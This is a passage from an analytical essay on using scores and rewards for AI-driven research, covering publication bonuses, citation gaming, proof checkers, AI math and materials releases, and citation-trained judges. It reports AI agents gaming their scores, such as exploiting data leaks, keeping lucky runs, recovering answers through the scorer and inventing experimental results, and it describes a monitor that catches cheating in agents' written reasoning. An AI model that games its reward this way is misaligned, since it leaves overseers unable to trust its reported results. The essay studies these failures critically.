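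If the number of papers is the only reward in GRPO training, halving that reward changes nothing, because GRPO's updates don't depend on the reward's scale. To weaken its effect, the lab would have to train for fewer steps, penalize the model for moving far from its original behavior, or give the count less weight relative to some other reward.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would specify what a worker gets for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody writes such contracts, because people can't think of every situation, writing everything down costs too much, and a court can't verify some of what matters. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, and call errors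 in them "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract didn't cover vases either would walk around it, because she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and she might also feel guilty. Law and custom fill the gaps in her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms, since nobody can write them all into a reward.

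Language models are trained on a lot of text about scientific norms, and one could probably explain that a scientist shouldn't report only the best of fifty runs. But if a model gets a higher reward for reporting only its best run, training will push it toward doing that.

Another remedy from economics is to sell the business to the worker, who then keeps all the profits and so has reason to consider everything that affects them. The equivalent for AI is to reward a system for the wider results of its work. For a research model, that might mean rewarding it for what its papers eventually contribute to their field. Most of that contribution comes long after training, and some of it can't be foreseen, so this remedy works least well for the most original research.

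Renegotiation is a more practical parallel. People often sign contracts they know are incomplete and revise them when they learn more. Labs can revise rewards in the same way, but only if somebody notices that the old reward has gone wrong.

### Cash for papers

Chinese universities ran something close to the bonus experiment. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 bonus policies from 100 of them, dating from 1999 to 2016. The universities paid between $30 and $165,000 for a paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science, a large citation database. By 2016 the average bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was $43,783, while the average professor's salary was around $8,600 a year.

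One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal between 2004 and 2009, roughly one a week, and collected more than half of all the bonuses his university paid. He looked for new crystal structures and reported them one after another. The papers may all have been correct, and the university received the publications it had offered to pay for. But he did no long-term research in those years.

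Quan and colleagues didn't test whether the bonuses changed how much people published, so the professor's case is only anecdotal evidence. They also found that corrections to papers by Chinese authors rose from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016, far outpacing the number of papers, which rose about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013. Authors may have become more careless, or authors and journals may have become more willing to fix mistakes.

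In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) provide better evidence about the effect of bonuses. They obtained records of all 110,870 research articles submitted to *Science* from 2000 to 2009 and analyzed 30 countries, 11 of which introduced new incentives to publish in that period. China, South Korea and Turkey introduced cash bonuses. Germany and Spain linked publications to salary or promotion. Six others, including Australia and Norway, linked them to universities' funding. They compared submissions and publications before and after each change, allowing for research spending, worldwide trends and fixed differences between countries.

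| Incentive | Submissions to *Science* | Publications in *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | +46% | No detectable change |
| University funding | +24% | No detectable change |
| Salary or promotion | +12% | +34% |

More authors submitted papers to *Science*, though the bonuses went only to those who published. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) points out that poor submissions waste the time of editors and reviewers. The journal's reviewers apparently still kept weaker papers out, but they had to read many more of them.

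The table makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The estimated effect of cash on publications is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly half to a rise of more than three quarters. The evidence that career incentives work depends on two countries. Franzoni and colleagues also say they can't establish causes, since countries may have made other changes at the same time, and that one famous journal may not be typical.

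The universities' early policies often paid the same for any indexed paper, but later ones mostly paid according to the journal's rank. Zhejiang University raised its bonus for *Nature* and *Science* papers from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015, and stopped paying for papers in several lesser journals. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports that two ministries told institutions that year to stop paying bonuses for papers. They also banned promoting people solely on the number of their papers or citations.

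### Citations in Italy

Under a reform that followed a 2010 law, anyone in Italy who wants to become an associate or full professor must first qualify nationally. In the sciences, candidates had to beat a threshold on at least two of three indicators: articles, citations and the h-index. At first, each threshold was the median for people who already held the position. A committee of five then judged those who passed. The indicators included researchers' citations of their own papers.

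Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national figures. They defined a country's inwardness as

inwardness = 100 × citations from papers by the country's own researchers / all citations to the country's papers

Researchers raise this number when they cite their own work, or when they join a "citation club" of colleagues in the same country who agree to cite one another. Honest citations between researchers in the same country also raise it, so evidence of gaming comes from comparing how the number changes in different countries.

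Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% in 2000 to 30.73% in 2016. Up to 2008 it grew at about the same pace as in ten other rich countries. From 2008 to 2016 it rose by 8.29 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.98 for all eleven countries. Germany had the second-largest rise, at 5.47 points. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields.

The new rules could still explain the rise, even though it began slightly before them, because the data group citations by the year of the cited paper. Someone who cited her own 2009 paper in 2012 would raise the figure for 2009. Baccini and colleagues also considered two other causes. Papers with foreign coauthors can raise inwardness, but Italy had no unusual increase in them. Italian researchers might instead have moved to narrower topics that mostly interested other Italians. The data don't directly rule this out, but it would be a strange coincidence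 for it to happen in most fields, only in Italy, and just as the rules changed.

National figures can't show who changed their behavior, but Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, followed more than 15,000 individual Italian professors. After adjusting for factors such as how many earlier papers each professor could cite, they found self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average. Rates rose in all disciplines and ranks, by an amount that depended on how much a professor stood to gain. There were few extreme cases, so this looks more like a small shift by many people than fraud by a few. Abramo and colleagues add that some of the increase may be legitimate, because professors who know citations count may take more care to credit their own relevant work.

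*The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) disputes this entire account, using a database of the world's 100,000 most cited scientists. The findings may be compatible, since scientists that prominent hardly needed extra citations to pass a threshold.

A citation to an Italian paper therefore became weaker evidence of foreign interest in it, though this does not show that Italian research got worse. Citation behavior changed even though the Italian rules combined several indicators with expert judgment, which is common advice for preventing abuse.

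### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents were scored on their research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

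The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. In the main task, a model has to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model has to learn from them. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

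The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best possible result is 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 total hours of work and about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the human results to start from. The gap is still large for the price. The agents made much more progress when each had a different vague direction to explore, because otherwise they soon converged on similar ideas.

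The agents also gamed the score. They exploited accidental patterns in the data that revealed answers without help from the weak model, kept the luckiest of many random runs, and used the scoring system to recover some of the answers they were supposed to predict. The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game, but none of them predicted these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extreme, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

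Even an honest agent can get an inflated score if it has unlimited submissions. Suppose 100 versions of a method each have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on the same 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 73.6% by luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents tune against their test set. So 0.97 isn't a held-out result, although the test data were separate from the training data.

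The results on other tasks are more informative. The researchers took two methods they considered representative and applied them to judging mathematical answers and computer code, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

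Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's own training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results vanished in production, which is a little strong for one trial of one idea with a simple way of reading the model's preferences. Anthropic's announcement calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method behind the 0.97 may never have had this test. Still, they think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with, and a high PGR on one dataset doesn't show whether a method would work on others.

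### The follow-up

Anthropic's August 2026 study had stronger safeguards. Claude had to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as deception, flattery and violating privacy, one at a time. Each method's score was the share it closed of the safety gap, which is the distance between the model's original result and a perfect one. Each behavior usually had three to five benchmarks, so a trick that worked on one wouldn't necessarily help on the rest. Another agent read every proposed method before it ran, and the rules excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

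Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behavior. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude hadn't seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals by six experienced researchers. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so the comparison mostly shows the value of feedback from a score.

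The result on a large commercial model was also better this time. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. The figure for the released version is 72%.

A monitor, also a Claude model, searched about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts because they still tend to show up in the model's written reasoning, and warns that this may not be true of future models. The first study gave no comparable rate, so we can't tell whether cheating became rarer.

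Better measurement alone doesn't explain the second study's success, since the problems and models also differed. Withheld benchmarks can miss the same problems as the visible ones, much as Faraday's held-out tasks used the same type of judge as its training tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to catch, that accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody tested, and that the gains may not survive further training.

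### Bad measures or unmeasurable value

Bermejo Barrera might take this gaming as proof that the value of research cannot be measured. A lab might reply that Italy and Anthropic used flawed measures and should design better ones.

Gaming alone doesn't support the first view, because it also happens where the goal is easy to measure. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle around hitting targets without finishing the race. Winning was easy to measure, and OpenAI could have rewarded that instead.

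Recognizing gaming also requires being able to tell that the work is worse than its score. Anthropic's researchers could see that ignoring the weak model didn't solve the problem of learning from one. People who can make such judgments can often improve the measure too. Italy, for example, could have excluded self-citations from the start.

Each fix to a measure tends to leave something else to exploit. Excluding self-citations, for example, doesn't stop colleagues from citing one another. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues suggests why. When a system can vary its behavior freely, the only proxy that is completely safe to optimize ranks behavior exactly as the true reward does, and a lab that knew that ranking wouldn't need a proxy. In practice, a lab can accept some risk as long as it finds out soon enough when a measure has failed.

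A new dataset showed within days which of the methods in Anthropic's first study were general. A new theory may have no such test for twenty years, and by then the lab may have trained many generations of models on a reward that undervalued it. Nobody can foresee the later uses of knowledge, and this limits what better design can achieve, especially for original work. For such work, a lab may have to rely less on the score, just as the university in the example did best by paying no bonus.

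## Research that a machine can check

A new theory may go untested for twenty years, but a lab can often find out within hours whether a proof is valid. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, for example, a computer can check every step. This check tests the content of the work, so Bermejo Barrera's complaint that assessors see only outward signs doesn't apply.

Verifiers check only whether a result is correct, and some check this more fully than others. A lab that uses one still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant and whether the result is worth having.

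### What a pass establishes

A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from certain axioms and definitions. One check can cover infinitely many cases, as when Lean accepts a proof that there is no largest prime number. The checker could have a bug that lets an invalid proof through, and Lean's developers published a post-mortem of one such bug in August 2026. These bugs are rare and a smaller worry than the problems discussed below.

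A test suite runs a program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests.

A numerical objective gives each candidate a number, such as the length of a delivery route. If a program finds a 900-kilometer route through twenty cities, we know a route of that length is possible. We don't know whether a shorter one exists or whether the customers wanted the deliveries.

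### A wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version that looks right but is false. That version refers to the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a meaningful statement, although it would reject any attempt to prove it.

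A formal statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because a system may be able to prove it. If the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally covered only n = 4, the checker would accept a proof, but Fermat already proved that case in the seventeenth century.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a theorem's statement is right by reading it, which is far less work than reading the proof. But some statements depend on definitions that Lean's main library doesn't yet contain. Stating one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of extra code. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's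 author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

The author thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against a random slip in the definition of one group, because such a slip would probably make the list wrong, and then no proof would exist. The proof is weaker evidence against an error that the system introduced because the error made the statement easier to prove.

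### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024), showed that a language model could find new mathematics by raising a score. One of its problems uses a grid of 3⁸ = 6,561 points, each with eight coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line. The language model wrote short programs that ranked the points, and a fixed routine added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The score was the size of the resulting set. The largest set known before FunSearch had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

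AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, can rewrite much longer programs. A user supplies a starting program and another program that scores it. In each round, AlphaEvolve shows a language model some earlier versions with their scores, and the model proposes changes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The method taught in school multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49, and AlphaEvolve's uses complex numbers and takes 48. The reduction grows with size, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 matrix whose entries are smaller matrices. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying AlphaEvolve's method five times takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's.

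The number 48 alone doesn't show what was new. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd published a method that also multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. But it relies on xy being equal to yx, which is true of numbers and generally false of matrices, so it can't be applied recursively to the smaller matrices within a larger one. If DeepMind had scored methods by counting multiplications and had forgotten to require that they work when xy and yx differ, AlphaEvolve could have got the same score by rediscovering a less useful method. The count also excludes additions and the time a computer spends moving numbers, so fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program.

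Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) found a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers. Later that year, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. They also found it was good at exploiting carelessly written scoring programs, such as ones that allowed too much rounding error.

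Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to its computers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. The score was close to what Google wanted, because spare capacity is valuable to it whatever anyone thinks of the algorithm. But for the matrix method, someone still has to decide how much one fewer multiplication matters.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

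On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly convert this to $100 to $1,000.

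The most celebrated paper is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, where a quantity called the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that a human who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to mean something else.

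Other papers in the release are less reliable. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

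One mistake removed three papers because they depended on one another. The same could happen to the release's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which relies on two other papers in the release. The problem asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. If each of the three papers had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, the solution would have about an 86% chance of being sound. Adding up the value of the papers one by one would miss this dependence.

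About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, and its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said otherwise, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" next to the title could easily assume that a computer had checked the conjecture.

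### What a count of solved problems measures

The count of 372 depends on what OpenAI chose to count. It reported full solutions to 63% of the problems, solutions to special cases of another 27%, and lesser progress on the remaining tenth or so. Counting papers instead of problems nearly doubles the total without adding any mathematics. In either count, the theorem about the zeta function has the same weight as a special case of an obscure conjecture.

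The success rate depends just as much on which problems are on the list. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted, while Leech and colleagues note that the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. A lower rate on a harder list could still be the better result.

Somebody had to judge which problems belonged on the list, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it chose the 4,000. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, it called the problems "of substantial interest to their respective mathematical communities" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, so that judgment came from the company that solved them. Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems produced that ranking.

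Much of the judgment, though, came from mathematicians long before OpenAI was involved. Lech's conjecture was already well known because specialists had spent decades on it. Erdős chose the problems for his prizes before anyone had solved them. A proof checker and a list of respected problems together make a good score, but the judgment of importance comes from the list, so the score can't assess a theorem that answers a question no one had asked.

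Kontorovich's comparison with the Fields Medal is based on how remarkable it would be for a person to achieve the result. That is a reasonable guide to importance while hard problems remain difficult to solve, but a worse one when a model can solve hundreds of them in a batch. The prices in SWE-Lancer had the same limitation.

The importance of a result can also change quickly. An AI-assisted proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and the October theorem's claim about the zeta function is a special case of it. The October paper also covers a family of related functions, and its method may have other uses, but a score from October could already be out of date.

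### Correct proofs that nobody uses

Anthropic's Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. The proof was so large that the Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to check it, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call this impressive but think the code probably has little lasting value. Mathematicians had accepted a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so they already had little doubt that it was true.

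Checking a result that nobody doubts is like a firm paying for a test when it will stay out of the project whatever the result. A check is worth most when people doubt the answer, as they did with OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Avigad and colleagues call the written version mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the result was right.

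Some people think the value of formalizing a known theorem lies in what people can do with the code afterwards. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already working on. That team found that tidying up the generated code was more trouble than starting again. Lean would accept either version, so a reward based only on whether Lean accepts the code would treat them as equal. A lab could add a reward for shorter or more reusable code, but it would then have to decide what makes code reusable.

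After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) replies by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. Mathematicians had also published many of the problems as open questions, which is close to asking for solutions. But someone who poses a problem may want to understand why the answer is true, and a checked proof that no one can follow doesn't help them understand.

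Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. He expects mathematicians would find many uses if they understood the papers' new ideas, and adds that AI systems might do the understanding instead. In either case, much of the value depends on work done after the proof.

### 2.2 million crystals

Chemists can also use a numerical objective to search for new materials. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind described GNoME, a system that proposes crystals and predicts their energy. They then calculated the energy of promising candidates more carefully using quantum mechanics. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other known materials with the same ingredients has lower energy, since otherwise it would tend to break down into that combination.

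DeepMind's headline figure was 2.2 million new crystals, which were stable compared with the materials known beforehand. When the team also compared the new crystals with one another, about 381,000 remained stable. Both figures are correct, but they are based on comparisons with different sets of materials.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined the list of stable crystals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many were small variations on known materials. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, making them poor candidates for almost any product. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, cite this criticism as a case of Goodhart's law and describe the crystals as largely impossible to make and not useful.

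DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the paper and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. The paper gives the number as 736. This is good evidence that the predictions can be right, and evidence against the idea that most of the crystals are impossible to make. It does less to answer the complaint about novelty, because the scientists made these crystals without using GNoME's list.

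The dispute is mostly about what the energy calculation was supposed to show. It can rule out many crystals that would fall apart, which saves chemists time, but it doesn't test whether a crystal is easy to make or conducts electricity well. Someone looking for a better battery could add a test for conductivity and might find a few excellent candidates among the 381,000. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves expected some of the compounds to be interesting.

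### A limit of two papers a month

When papers become easy to produce, the work of judging them falls on other people. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

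Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. One month isn't much evidence, and the cap has no effect on the many researchers who post fewer than two papers a month. The figures also don't show how much of the growth is poor work. Some of it may be good research that people can now finish faster.

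The limit is a crude count, because it treats a minor paper and a major theorem the same. Under it, a single submitter would need thirty years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts to arXiv. OpenAI put them on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. But arXiv can justify a limit without measuring the value of papers, because its moderators can only read so many.

### Robots in a maze

Some researchers think aiming at a score can be a mistake even when the score is exactly right. The steps that lead to a discovery may look like moves in the wrong direction, so a system that always follows the score will avoid them.

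Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They used an evolutionary algorithm to find simulated robots that could get through a maze. In each generation, the algorithm copied and randomly altered the more successful robots. One version rewarded robots for ending close to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, this drew them into dead ends near the exit, but the route to the exit first led away from it.

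Another version, called novelty search, ignored the exit. It rewarded a robot for ending up somewhere that earlier robots hadn't:

novelty = average distance from the robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots

Robots soon stopped getting rewards for running into the same dead end, so the search moved on to other parts of the maze. Each method had 40 attempts at the harder maze.

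| What the algorithm rewarded | Attempts that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| Being close to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 4 of 40 |
| Ending up somewhere new | 39 of 40 |

In the easier maze, rewarding closeness usually worked, but it took about three times as many trials as novelty search.

The experiment is a strong argument against one kind of score, but not against scoring in general, since novelty is also a number that the algorithm is designed to increase. Lehman and Stanley measured novelty well by comparing the robots' final positions, because position is what matters in a maze. It is much harder to measure how different one paper is from another. The walls also helped by limiting where a robot could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, robots could be novel by wandering off in endless new directions, and novelty search rarely reached the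 exit. Research is more like the open maze, because a paper can be new but pointless in endless ways.

Falck and colleagues raise a similar objection to benchmarks with automatic scores. They argue that systems that optimize for such scores produce adaptations but not exaptations, which in biology are traits that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Feathers, for example, may have kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. Falck and colleagues add that almost nothing a great invention depended on "was conceived with that invention in mind".

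FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have made discoveries by raising a score. One reason may be that neither builds only on its best-scoring programs. AlphaEvolve keeps different kinds of programs in its database, including some with lower scores, so that later versions can build on them. Wen and colleagues' agents also did much better when each started in a different direction. These systems use the score to recognize a good result, but they don't require every step toward it to raise the score.

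A proof checker also can't lead a system into a dead end the way distance did in the maze, because it doesn't measure how close an attempt is to a proof. An attempt one step from a proof fails just like a hopeless one. This avoids rewarding attempts that only seem close, but it also means that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

OpenAI's release contains evidence for both sides. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he likes, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He and Sabine Braun used it in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert later extended the work in a second paper. The trick and both papers turned up in the model's solutions to two problems that Sauer thinks "could not be farther apart". The model reached a stated goal using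 ideas that people had developed for other reasons.

That makes the success of score-driven systems harder to interpret. They may be very good at combining existing ideas to reach known goals, but still depend on somebody producing ideas whose use isn't yet clear. A lab that rewarded its models only for solving listed problems would not reward them for the next trick like Sauer's unless it helped with one of those problems.

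## Citations and peer review as rewards

A proof checker and a list of open problems can't show whether a theorem matters when it answers a question nobody had asked. Other researchers' reactions may eventually show this, as reviewers accept or reject the paper and later authors build on it or ignore it. In 2026, several research groups trained models to predict these reactions and used the predictions to reward other models for proposing research ideas.

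The data is easy to get because researchers have already produced it, and it covers millions of papers, including many that answered no listed question. Bermejo Barrera would object that a citation is only an act of recognition. If he is right, a lab might learn little about an idea's worth even from a perfect prediction of how researchers will receive it.

### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues want AI systems to have scientific taste, which they describe as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They define a paper's impact as all the citations it can expect to receive:

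impact = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …

where cₜ is the number of new citations in year t after publication and E stands for the expected value. The sum has no last year, so it can be infinite. If one paper gets five citations a year forever and another gets ten, both totals are infinite, but the gap between them after n years is 5n and keeps growing. Tong and colleagues therefore compare papers by the gap.

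Nobody can observe an infinite sum of expected values, so the training data uses the citations that papers had received by December 2025. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that neither paper has more citations just because it is older or belongs to a larger field. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This left 696,758 pairs, more than half of them in physics.

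Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. During training it got a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Citation counts make this reward as easy to check as a proof, but they don't show which paper is better.

The counts can also conflict with the definition of impact. A risky kind of paper that occasionally gets a thousand citations can have a higher expected total than a safe kind, yet lose most pairwise comparisons with it. A judge rewarded for picking the winners will therefore learn to favor safe papers, as a tournament does.

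Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 728 new pairs of papers in which one had at least twice as many citations as the other. The 30-billion-parameter version picked the more cited paper 66.3% of the time before training and 80.6% after. The best commercial model they tried, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, reached 75.7%. In a revised version of the paper, which uses a different test set, the judge scored 82.7% and GPT-5.4, a newer general model, nearly matched it at 81.6%.

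Some of this accuracy may come from memory. In one pair of physics papers from 2010, the judge correctly chose the one whose method "has become a standard tool" for analyzing particle collisions, but it was using knowledge of what happened after 2010. Papers from 2025 are a better test of foresight, because the model had less chance to read about their later success. On 514 pairs of 2025 papers, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 78.2%. The model seems to keep most of its ability on these newer papers, although the pairs were fairly easy because each matched a paper from the top quarter of its subfield with one from the bottom quarter.

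### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator takes the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It generates eight follow-ups for each paper, and the judge compares them in a tournament to set the rewards.

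Tong and colleagues measured progress by having three large language models vote on which of two ideas would receive more citations, one from the trained generator and one from the same generator before training. The trained version, with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of the votes. But a generator trained with a judge that wasn't trained on citations won 73.0%. If 50% means no improvement, this second generator achieved almost three quarters of the gain without any citation data.

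The voters answered the same question that was used to set the reward, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. One voter preferred an idea from the trained generator partly because it was "better-branded". The experiment shows that the generator learned to write abstracts that language models predict people will cite.

The generated abstracts also report results from experiments that were never run. One claims that a new training method recovers more correct answers than existing ones. The untrained generator also invented results, since its instructions asked for something like an ordinary abstract. But training on real abstracts gives a judge little basis for marking such claims down, because the experiments in real papers have usually been run. Training the generator against that judge could therefore reward increasingly bold inventions.

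### A harder test

Later in 2026, Xin and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on new data, alongside their own reward model, IdeaReward. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model picked the right idea. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pairs | Scientific Judge | IdeaReward |
|---|---|---|
| More cited against less cited | 60.6% | 72.4% |
| Accepted against rejected by reviewers | 51.6% | 67.8% |
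| Human idea against AI idea | 20% | 98% |
| Two AI ideas | 52% | 94% |

The fall from 80.6% to 60.6% on citations looks like a failure to replicate, but the two tests asked for different abilities.

| | Tong and colleagues | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | Title, abstract and real date | Anonymous proposal without results |
| What the two papers share | Subfield and approximate date | Category, three-month period and nearly the same topic |
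| Fields | All of arXiv | Artificial intelligence |
| Publication dates | Up to 2024 | January 2025 to July 2026 |
| Winner's lead | At least twice the citations | At least twice the citations per day |

Xin and colleagues had a language model turn each paper into a proposal with a title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan, leaving out the results and the names of new methods. A judge can't succeed on these pairs by noticing that one paper comes from Google or has a more fashionable topic. The papers are also more recent, so luck has more influence on their citation counts.

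The scoring doesn't explain the drop. Tong and colleagues showed each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. Xin and colleagues were more lenient and gave half credit for a tie. Their pairs seem to be hard for all the systems, because Scientific Judge did best on citations among the 23 existing systems they tried, and GPT-5.5 got 58.8%.

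The results on peer review differ for a similar reason. Tong and colleagues reported 87.7% for submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, but they chose papers from opposite ends of the reviewers' rankings, typically about 6 points apart on a 10-point scale. Xin and colleagues required a gap of only half a point between an accepted paper and a rejected one.
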